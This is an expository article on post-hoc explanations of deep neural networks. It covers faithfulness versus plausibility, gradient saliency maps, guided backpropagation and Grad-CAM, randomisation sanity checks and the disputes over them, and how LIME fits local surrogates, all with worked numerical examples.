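# Post-hoc explanations of deep networks and their faithfulness

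## What a post-hoc explanation is and when it is faithful

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that a separate procedure produces after training. The models are mostly deep neural networks, whose outputs depend on millions or billions of learned numbers that nobody can usefully read one by one. The explanation is shorter, such as a heatmap over the pixels of an X-ray or a small decision tree that gives nearly the same answers as the network. Because the procedure is separate from the network, its result is not guaranteed to match what the network computes, even when a heatmap looks right to a radiologist.

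People want such explanations for different reasons. When a network misclassifies an image, a list of the pixels that mattered might show its developer why. Scientists hope explanations will lead to discoveries. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that depends on several genes acting together. A network could fit this pattern where classical statistics would miss it, and an explanation might then point to the genes. The paper also discusses models that are right for the wrong reasons, for instance because a watermark happens to appear on the images of one class. A classifier that relies on the watermark does well on any test set with the same watermark and badly elsewhere, and its accuracy alone will not reveal the fault.

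US law requires a creditor who refuses a loan to send the applicant a notice of the principal reasons. The CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, interprets the rule to mean that these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the statute and the official interpretation still stand, although the agency withdrew its 2022 guidance on complex algorithms in 2025. The notices are meant partly to discourage discrimination, and an inaccurate explanation would defeat that purpose because a creditor could state a harmless reason in place of the real one.

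### Scores and gradients

A deep network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms many weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and passes the results through a nonlinear function. This is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, the whole network would reduce to a single layer of weighted sums. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Logits of 6, 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 98%, 1.8% and 0.2%.

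The gradient of a score with respect to the input contains one number per input feature, the rate at which the score changes when that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. In a ReLU network, the score is linear within small regions of the input space, so the gradient describes exactly how the score changes inside one region but may be badly wrong just beyond its edge.

### Attributions and surrogates

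The two main kinds of post-hoc explanation are attributions and surrogates. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, meant to show how much each feature contributed to an output. A saliency map is an attribution drawn as a heatmap over the pixels of an image. A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a weighted sum or a decision tree, fitted to imitate the network. Both kinds can be local, covering one input or its surroundings, or global, covering the whole model. For a network that predicts deaths in intensive care, a global attribution gives age a single importance score, while a local one gives it a separate score for each patient.

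The families overlap more than this suggests. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that eight popular attribution methods all amount to fitting a linear surrogate around the input. They differ only in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure the error of the fit.

To say what a feature contributed, one needs an input in which the feature is absent, but most networks have no way to represent absence. The user therefore picks a reference input, or baseline, to stand for it. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise asking what one wants to measure differences against. They used an image of pure background for handwritten digits and the usual frequencies of the four letters for DNA. Many methods are designed to satisfy completeness, meaning that the features'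 attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. If a classifier gives a photo a score of 0.9 and a black baseline image 0.1, the pixels' attributions must sum to 0.8.

Replacing features with reference values can produce off-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data. If a grey square covers the dog's head in a photo, the network's output may depend as much on the square as on the missing head. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that tabular data has the same problem. If two columns always hold equal values, setting only one of them to zero creates a row that could never occur.

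A surrogate is usually judged by its fidelity, which is how often, or how closely, its outputs match those of the model it imitates. High fidelity does not establish that the two work in the same way. For example, if every ship in a collection of photos is afloat, a classifier that responds to hulls and one that responds to water will agree on the whole collection, but they will disagree on a photo of a ship in dry dock.

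Distillation trains one network to imitate another. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network, now usually called the student, on the output probabilities of a large one, the teacher. These probabilities, called soft targets, contain more information than the label alone. For example, a network has a very small chance of mistaking a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of mistaking it for a carrot. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) notes that high probabilities for several classes suggest that an image lies near the boundary between them. To make the small probabilities larger, Hinton and colleagues divided the logits by a "temperature" above 1 before applying softmax. At a temperature of 4, logits of 6, 2 and 0 give 63%, 23% and 14%. The student is trained at the same temperature,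 often with the true labels as an additional target.

Hinton and colleagues trained a student network to reproduce a teacher network's outputs with less computation, not to explain them. They proposed identifying a network's knowledge with its mapping from inputs to outputs, whatever weights produce it. On that view, a perfect student has all the teacher's knowledge. But the student may compute the same mapping in a different way, so an explanation of how it works need not hold for the teacher.

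### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does and what its output depends on. Plausibility is how right the explanation seems to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome if the judge believes it gives the model's real grounds. Such explanations are easy to generate. A text generator trained on explanations written by people will produce similar ones, but nothing ensures that they describe the model's computation.

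Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone able to judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Explanations can also improve users' performance without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. The argument against human ratings seems right for ordinary networks, but it is weaker when researchers have planted a known rule in a model, since they can compare the explanation with the rule.

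Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input, the random seed or the training run changes slightly. Some researchers use it to test faithfulness, assuming that a model treats similar inputs similarly for similar reasons. Failing this test is stronger evidence against faithfulness than passing is evidence for it, because a procedure that returned the same heatmap for every image would be perfectly stable.

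Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any method to be strictly faithful, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information and will deviate from the model on some inputs. They wanted faithfulness measured by degree, perhaps for one task or one region of inputs at a time, and wanted models built to be interpretable to face the same tests. Researchers have since proposed many formal measures, but Shanklin and colleagues show that some of them rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to the faithfulness requirement itself, under which an explanation must be accurate but the exact claim to be checked is left unspecified.

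### A linear model with four features

For a simple enough model, full faithfulness is possible. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula:

score = 20 + 4 × (years in current job) + 0.5 × (monthly income in hundreds of dollars) − 6 × (missed payments) + 0 × (last digit of phone number)

An applicant with 3 years in the job, an income of 4,000 dollars, 2 missed payments and a phone number ending in 7 scores 20 + 12 + 20 − 12 + 0 = 40. The table splits that score in two ways, once relative to a reference input of all zeros, which scores 20, and once relative to a typical applicant, who scores 55.

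| Feature | Weight | This applicant | Typical applicant | Contribution against zeros | Contribution against typical applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | −8 |
| Income (hundreds) | 0.5 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| Missed payments | −6 | 2 | 0 | −12 | −12 |
| Phone digit | 0 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | 20 | −15 |

Each contribution is the weight times the applicant's value minus the reference value, that is, weight × (applicant − reference). Both columns satisfy completeness, since 40 − 20 = 20 and 40 − 55 = −15. Yet three years in the job raise the score in one column and lower it in the other, because the columns compare the applicant with different references.

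Once someone has chosen a reference input, different ways of measuring a feature's contribution to this model's score give the same answer. The slope for missed payments is −6 for every applicant, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 from the reference gives −12. Removing the feature, by setting missed payments back to 0, raises the score by 12. Missed payments' share of the total is also −12, because no feature's effect depends on the value of any other. The weights and the constant fully specify the model, so anyone who has them can work out any applicant's score and the effect of any change.

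Even on a linear model, the methods do not all report the same quantity. Han and colleagues showed that some return the weights and others the weights times the inputs, and the two can rank features differently. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two investments, one that grows by a factor of 1.05 in ten years and one that grows by a factor of 10. An extra dollar would grow more in the second, which has the larger weight. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first has the larger weight times input, accounting for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars.

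A faithful description of a model can mislead anyone who takes it for a description of the world. Haufe and colleagues consider a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because blood pressure rises with age, a good model may need a weight on age to subtract the part of blood pressure that age explains. An explanation that reports this weight is faithful, but a doctor who concludes from it that age and the disease go together is mistaken. An auditor who finds a weight on sex or race and infers that the model exploits that attribute may be making the same mistake, since the weight may serve to cancel the attribute's influence on another feature. Haufe and colleagues count this against the explanation methods, but it is perhaps fairer to blame the inference, which needs facts about the data that can't be obtained from the model alone.

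### Where slope, removal and share come apart

In a nonlinear model the three quantities differ. For example, the slope of *x*² at *x* = 3 is 6. Multiplying that slope by the distance to zero gives an estimated drop of 18, but setting *x* to zero lowers the output by only 9.

When a model has two inputs, the effect of removing one can also differ from its share of the output. Sarpong and Commey take the product *x*₁ · *x*₂ at the point (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference input. The output is 1. Removing either input alone lowers it by 1, so the two removal effects add up to 2, twice the amount to be explained. A method that satisfies completeness and treats the inputs alike must give each a share of one half. If the reference input is (1, 0) instead, only *x*₂ differs from it, so *x*₂ receives all the credit for the same output.

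Shrikumar and colleagues give an example of the opposite error. Their small ReLU network outputs *x*₁ + *x*₂ until the sum reaches 1, and outputs 1 for any larger sum. At (1, 1), both slopes are zero, and removing either input leaves the output at 1 because the other input is enough to keep it there. Both measures therefore assign no importance to either input, even though removing both would reduce the output to 0. Dividing the output equally would again give each input a half.

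The choice can affect a loan applicant. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Delinquency independently adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A standard rule from game theory averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could change, so it assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use. A notice with room for two reasons then lists delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

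More careful calculation will not remove this problem. Ancona and colleagues studied five attribution methods and proved that the attributions for every possible set of features add up to the effect of removing that set only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. In that case, all five methods give the same attributions. A single number per feature cannot represent effects that features have only in combination. Surrogates have a similar limit. Han and colleagues proved that however well a simple model fits the network in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least as large as the worst error of the best simple model over all inputs. It therefore makes little sense to ask for the best explanation of an output without specifying the range of inputs it should cover.

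A local explanation can also be exactly correct and reveal nothing about the model's behaviour elsewhere. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, proved a version of this for tabular data. They start with all the functions that match the model's prediction at one input, then keep only those that also match the explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining functions can produce fewer patterns of answers on a random sample of inputs. If we know only that the model is differentiable, its gradient at a point is not informative, because a differentiable function can have any slope at that point and still take any values further away. The gradient becomes informative when the model's slopes and curvature are known to be small, because its output and slope then change only gradually. Günther and colleagues think the negative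 result may matter little to a developer looking for a bug. It matters more to someone refused a loan, who has an explanation for a single input and usually no guarantee about how sharply the model's answers can change around it.

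## Gradient heatmaps and the test with randomised weights

A gradient taken at a single input may reveal little about a model's behaviour elsewhere, but it costs only one pass back through the network, and many heatmaps for image classifiers start from it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed such maps for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photos sorted into 1,000 classes. Near a given photo *I*₀, they approximated the logit *S* of a chosen class by a linear function:

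*S*(*I*) ≈ *w* · *I* + *b*, where *w* = ∂*S*/∂*I* at *I*₀

The vector *w* is the gradient, which backpropagation computes by applying the chain rule layer by layer, from the logit down to the pixels. Each pixel has three entries in *w*, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues plotted the largest absolute value of the three. A slight change to a bright pixel in the map would therefore raise or lower the score a lot.

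They expected such pixels to lie on the object. To test this, they used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest and had an error rate of 46.4%. The winning entry had an error rate of 29.9%, but it was trained on marked object locations, while their network was trained only on class labels.

A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each entry of the gradient by the corresponding input value. For the linear loan model, this gives each input's contribution relative to a reference of all zeros. A pixel whose value is zero always gets an attribution of zero, however strongly the score depends on it.

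### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Plain gradient maps look noisy. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, got much sharper pictures by changing one step of the backward pass. When the signal travelling back reaches a ReLU, the chain rule lets it through if the ReLU's input was positive on the way forward and sets it to zero otherwise. An earlier method, the deconvolutional network or DeconvNet, ignores the forward input and lets through only positive signals. Guided backpropagation applies both conditions, as in these four invented cases:

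| Input to the ReLU | Signal from the layer above | True gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation differs from the true gradient in the row with −0.4. A negative signal means that a unit lowers the score, and Springenberg and colleagues wanted to keep only the units that raise it. They noted that the result is not a true gradient. The difference can be large. For example, the function ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) and its gradient are zero everywhere, but guided backpropagation returns 1 for positive *x* because it removes the negative term that would cancel the positive one.

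*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that stops at the last convolutional layer instead of going back to the pixels. A convolutional layer slides many small filters over its input, and each filter *k* produces a feature map *A*ᵏ, a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each place. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all positions in a feature map, which gives one weight αₖ per filter, and then combines the maps:

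heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ *A*ᵏ)

Suppose one filter responds with 4 at a dog's head and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds with 3 on the grass and has a weight of −0.2. The heatmap shows 2 at the head and, after the ReLU, 0 on the grass. The heatmap is blurry because the grid is coarse. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the heatmap pixel by pixel with the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

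### Destroying what the network has learned

If a heatmap depends on what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

For the weight test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer that produces the logits and working down until no trained weights remained. After each step, it recomputed the heatmaps and compared them with the originals. This took 17 steps on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. The paper also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained, to find out which layers each method depended on. It repeated the tests on small networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing.

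For the label test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8, and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images. If a method produces the same heatmaps for it as for a network trained on the correct labels, the method cannot be explaining how images relate to their labels.

They measured similarity in four ways. The first two used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, once on signed attributions and once on their absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures window by window. The fourth correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 photos with pure noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

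Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed under both tests, and Adebayo and colleagues judged that they had passed. Grad-CAM's result depends somewhat on the measure, since its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed near the top of the range. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not change however much of the network was random. In a network that estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, guided backpropagation also produced virtually indistinguishable maps with trained and with random weights. In the test with shuffled labels, guided backpropagation's maps of digits changed visibly but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

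A bug made this result look stronger than it was. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that an error in Adebayo and colleagues' code kept the maps of both failing methods identical even when the early layers were random. In the corrected version, guided backpropagation still gave the same map after the last layer's weights were randomised. It therefore still fails the test, because the last layer determines which class the network predicts.

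Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, a related method that averages gradients along a path, had mixed results. A bird in one photo stayed recognisable in their maps through many steps of randomisation, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues attributed the bird's visibility to the multiplication by the input. When they replaced the gradient with random numbers, the product still showed the structure of the image, especially for digits on an empty background.

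### The edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. An edge detector would draw the same outline of a bird that a viewer finds in a heatmap, so the outline alone doesn't show that the network recognised the bird by its shape, though viewers are easily persuaded that it does.

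Edges can appear even in a true gradient. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a network that slides one 3×3 filter *w* over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at pixel (*i*, *j*) is

Σₖ Σₗ *a*(*i*+*k*, *j*+*l*) · *w*(*k*, *l*), with *k* and *l* running from −1 to 1

where *a* is 1 at positions where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform part of the image, all nine values of *a* agree and neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of ones and zeros differs from its surroundings, and so does the gradient. Since this happens with random filters too, some of the outline in a heatmap may come from the network's architecture and not from its training.

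### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image in a simple random network. The network has one convolutional layer with many random filters, a ReLU and a layer of random output weights. For a small image patch *y*, a filter *w* contributes to the backward pass only if it responded to the patch, which means *w* · *y* > 0. Random filters point in all directions, but those that respond all have a positive component along *y*. Averaging many of them cancels the components in other directions and leaves a copy of the patch that may differ in contrast.

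In the plain gradient, each filter is multiplied by its output weight, which is negative as often as positive, so the copies of each image patch cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the copies add up and the patches together form the image, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

Small filters help because averaging recovers a patch of 27 numbers far more easily than a whole photo. Nie and colleagues estimated that about a thousand filters are enough to recover 3×3 colour patches with an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, where every unit receives the entire image, even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than 64 filters did in a convolutional one.

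Trained weights are not random, so the theorem does not cover them directly. Nie and colleagues argue that training turns the full copy of the image into a partial one. The early filters of a trained network respond to edges and the later ones to more specific patterns, so patches of plain background drop out and the object remains. This makes the map look like an explanation, but the filtering does not depend on the class. They used VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, to compute maps for two randomly chosen classes for each of 10,000 ImageNet photos. Guided backpropagation maps differed far less between the classes than plain gradients did. They also altered a photo of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

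### How other backward rules lose the last layers

Sixt and colleagues found a different fault in a larger family of methods, which includes the common variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). These methods treat the class score as a quantity of relevance and pass it down the network. Each unit divides its share among the units below in proportion to their contributions. One popular rule counts only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries.

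A small example shows what happens when such matrices are multiplied. Suppose each layer has two units. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, and the second splits its relevance 40% to 60% between the same two units. After four such layers, relevance that started entirely on the first unit is split 57.5% to 42.5%, and relevance that started entirely on the second is split 56.7% to 43.3%, so the result barely depends on the starting point. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The multiple disappears when the software rescales the heatmap for display.

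Sixt and colleagues then tested trained networks, including VGG-16. The affected methods gave nearly identical maps for the correct class and a random one, and on one image the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same. Of the modified backward rules they tested, only DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, avoided the problem, because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT failed too. The plain gradient is also a product of matrices, but these matrices contain negative entries and their product does not collapse in this way.

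Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because the standard datasets contain one object per image, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. They also acknowledge that such maps may be good enough for some tasks, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local low-level features predict the disease and the images contain little conflicting evidence.

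### Adding the same function to every logit

The plain gradient passed the tests of Adebayo and colleagues, but Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that it can be changed at will without affecting a single prediction. Take a classifier with logits *f*ᵢ(*x*) and add the same function *g*(*x*) to all of them:

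new *p*ᵢ = exp(*f*ᵢ + *g*) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ + *g*) = exp(*g*) exp(*f*ᵢ) / [exp(*g*) Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ)] = *p*ᵢ

new ∇*f*ᵢ = ∇*f*ᵢ + ∇*g*

Every probability stays the same, and every logit gradient shifts by ∇*g*. If *g*(*x*) = *m* · *x*, where *m* is any picture, then ∇*g* = *m*, and if *m* has enough contrast, it will dominate the heatmap of every photo for every class. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on an altered copy of VGG19, a similar image classifier. The alteration made heatmaps computed from the logits consistently highlight the upper left corner, but it did not change those computed from the probabilities.

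This matters even for networks that nobody has tampered with. The usual training loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so it does not determine *g*, and an ordinary trained network has whatever *g* its training happened to produce.

The gradient of the log-probability does not have this weakness. It equals ∇*f*ᵢ − Σⱼ *p*ⱼ ∇*f*ⱼ, and since the probabilities sum to 1, ∇*g* cancels. Simonyan and colleagues had preferred logits when generating images typical of a class, because lowering the scores of rival classes is enough to raise a class's probability. The same dependence on rival scores removes *g* here. But Srinivas and Fleuret do not consider this gradient safe either. It is close to zero when the network is very confident, so noise can obscure it. Also, adding a tiny, high-frequency ripple to the loss can change the loss's slope enormously while hardly changing its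 value.

This makes it puzzling that logit gradients usually look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the logits also implicitly describe how likely each image is within its class, and that the gradients look like objects when this description matches the real data well. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, with a penalty that improves the match. The gradients became cleaner, although accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. These gradients were also better than a standard network's own gradients at picking out pixels that the standard network could do without. If gradients mainly described the particular classifier, another network's gradients should not do better than its own. But a simpler penalty on the size of the gradients worked about as well, so smoothness may account for part of the effect.

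### The dispute over the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of task may have determined the test's outcome. An MNIST image contains only a digit. If a random network already responds to the digit, a good method will highlight it for both that network and the trained one, and the two maps will agree even though the method is not at fault. In their causal diagram, the task influences both the trained model and the images used for the comparison, so it confounds the effect of the model on the map.

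They therefore built tasks in which a random network and a trained one should rely on different parts of the image. One task used pairs of photos, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. With the random network, guided backpropagation highlighted both photos. With the trained network, both it and the plain gradient highlighted only the espresso. Guided backpropagation therefore does respond to training, at least in some tasks, and the claim that it is independent of the model is too strong. But the result is compatible with the analysis of Nie and colleagues, in which trained convolutional filters determine which image patches remain in the map. Nie and colleagues also found that the method distinguishes poorly between classes within one trained network, and Yona and Greenfeld's example maps do not show otherwise.

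Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them had helped to develop LRP, one of the methods that do badly on the test. Randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones working as before. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of still water in a photo, no later layer can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the water dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a unit with random weights, and one group is ten times as active as the other. By their theorem, when the more active group's contribution is positive, the other group's contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

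Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, a classifier with such connections, and found that the new logits were still strongly correlated with the original ones. Since the network's behaviour stays similar, the map should too.

They also show that noise gets excellent marks. The SSIM of two maps *A* and *B* contains the factor

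(2σ_AB + *C*₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*₂)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and *C*₂ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of zero, so their similarity is close to zero, which the test counts as the best result. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, and this may be part of the reason they do so well.

Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how far the prediction fell. On this test, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The result may be compatible with the theory despite the apparent conflict, because in a photo with one main object, a method that partly redraws the object will mark regions that matter to the prediction, even if it would mark the same regions for any other class. Binder and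 colleagues acknowledge that blurring is an imperfect measure too, since it produces implausible images.

The test's outcome also depends on the kind of data. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) applied Integrated Gradients to Inception and to BERT, a language model, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. For images, the maps kept much of their structure under randomisation, and leaving out the multiplication by the input roughly halved the SSIM. For text, randomisation made the attributions dissimilar whether or not they were multiplied by the input. A text model represents each word as a long list of numbers with no visible pattern, and adding up the attributions over that list lets positive and negative values cancel. A method's failure on images is therefore weak evidence about its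 behaviour on text.

Binder and colleagues still accept the premise that changing a model's behaviour should change its explanation. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation changes the map, not to rank the methods that pass. A faithful map must pass in this limited sense, because a map that stays the same when the network's behaviour changes does not describe that behaviour. Passing is not sufficient, because random noise and a logit gradient with an arbitrary ∇*g* mixed into it also pass.

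### The test in current work

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to networks that locate objects in a scene, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses layer-by-layer randomisation to check the maps of a new image classifier. The maps produced after randomisation had a low rank correlation with the originals, which the paper takes to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That conclusion goes too far, because a low correlation shows that the maps depend on the weights, but not that they identify the right regions.

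Guided backpropagation is still used even though it fails the test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) includes it among the baselines for new heatmap methods. The paper's main comparison on VGG-16 measures faithfulness, localisation and robustness, but not randomisation. Guided backpropagation does well in this comparison. Its strongest pixel falls on the object in about 88% of cases, compared with 80% for Integrated Gradients and 46% for random maps. But a method that partly redraws the object would probably score well on such a measure even if its map did not depend on the class it is supposed to explain.

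## LIME and SHAP: fitting a simple model around one prediction

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether explanations could expose it. They chose 20 training photos of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran the photos through an early layer of Inception and trained a logistic regression, a weighted sum turned into a probability, on that layer's outputs. On 60 further photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever the photo had snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

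The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photos with the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, but the classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students then saw the same photos with explanations from LIME, a method that highlights the patches of an image that contributed to the prediction.

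| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment had no group that looked at the photos twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change, though probably not all of it. The task also suited LIME well, because snow fills whole patches of a photo and anyone can name it.

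### How LIME works

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It fits a local surrogate using only the model's outputs, so it works on any classifier, including ones without gradients. For a photo, it proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the photo into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
2. Make thousands of copies, each with a random set of patches greyed out.
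3. Ask the model for the probability of the chosen class on each copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original photo.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few patches to these probabilities.

For text, LIME removes words instead of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation of an input *x* as the surrogate *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *L* = Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² and π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

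Here *f* is the model, *z* is an altered copy, and *z*′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches the copy still has. *D* measures the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any surrogate that used more than *K* patches or words, with *K* often set to ten. Finding the best set of *K* exactly would take too long, so they chose the set with the lasso, a regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fitted the weights by least squares.

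"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested it on models simple enough to check: logistic regressions and decision trees trained on product reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words. LIME recovered over 90% of the words the models used. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to these models, though the test measured only which words LIME found, not whether it weighted them correctly.

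LIME also revealed a fault in a classifier that separated newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism with 94% accuracy. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost always in the atheist ones. On web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of these words did worse on the newsgroup test, at 88.6%, but better on the web pages, at 69.0%. Crowd workers who saw explanations of both classifiers were good at picking the one that did better on the web pages. In another experiment, workers with no training in machine learning greatly improved the first classifier by deleting suspicious words over three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in all.

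Explanations based on image patches can't capture some model behaviour. For example, if a model labels every sepia-toned photo "retro", greying out one patch at a time won't reveal that rule. A weighted sum can also fit badly when the model's output is strongly nonlinear near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

### Neighbourhood width and sampling noise

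The width σ can determine whether a feature appears to matter at all. Suppose a classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 if it finds snow on the left or the right of a photo, and 0.1 if it finds none. LIME queries four versions of the photo, with the left patch, the right patch, both or neither greyed out. If the squared distance is the number of grey patches, fitting a constant and one weight per patch gives:

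| Width σ | Weight of each snow patch |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.35 |
| Very large | 0.40 |

The output drops only in the version with both patches greyed out, and a narrow neighbourhood gives that version almost no weight. The surrogate with σ = 0.5 fits its neighbourhood very well, but it suggests that snow is irrelevant to the classifier, which uses only snow. Sarpong and Commey treat the choice of neighbourhood as part of an explanation's definition and want studies to report it.

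LIME's explanations can also vary between runs because it draws its copies at random. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant copies receive little weight, but this weighting also leaves fewer copies to learn from. With 50 patches, a copy is about equally likely to keep any number of them, so only about one copy in ten has fewer than five patches greyed out. If only those copies receive much weight, a fit to 5,000 copies depends mainly on about 500. The limit of *K* patches can then magnify small differences between runs, since a patch that just misses the limit disappears from the explanation.

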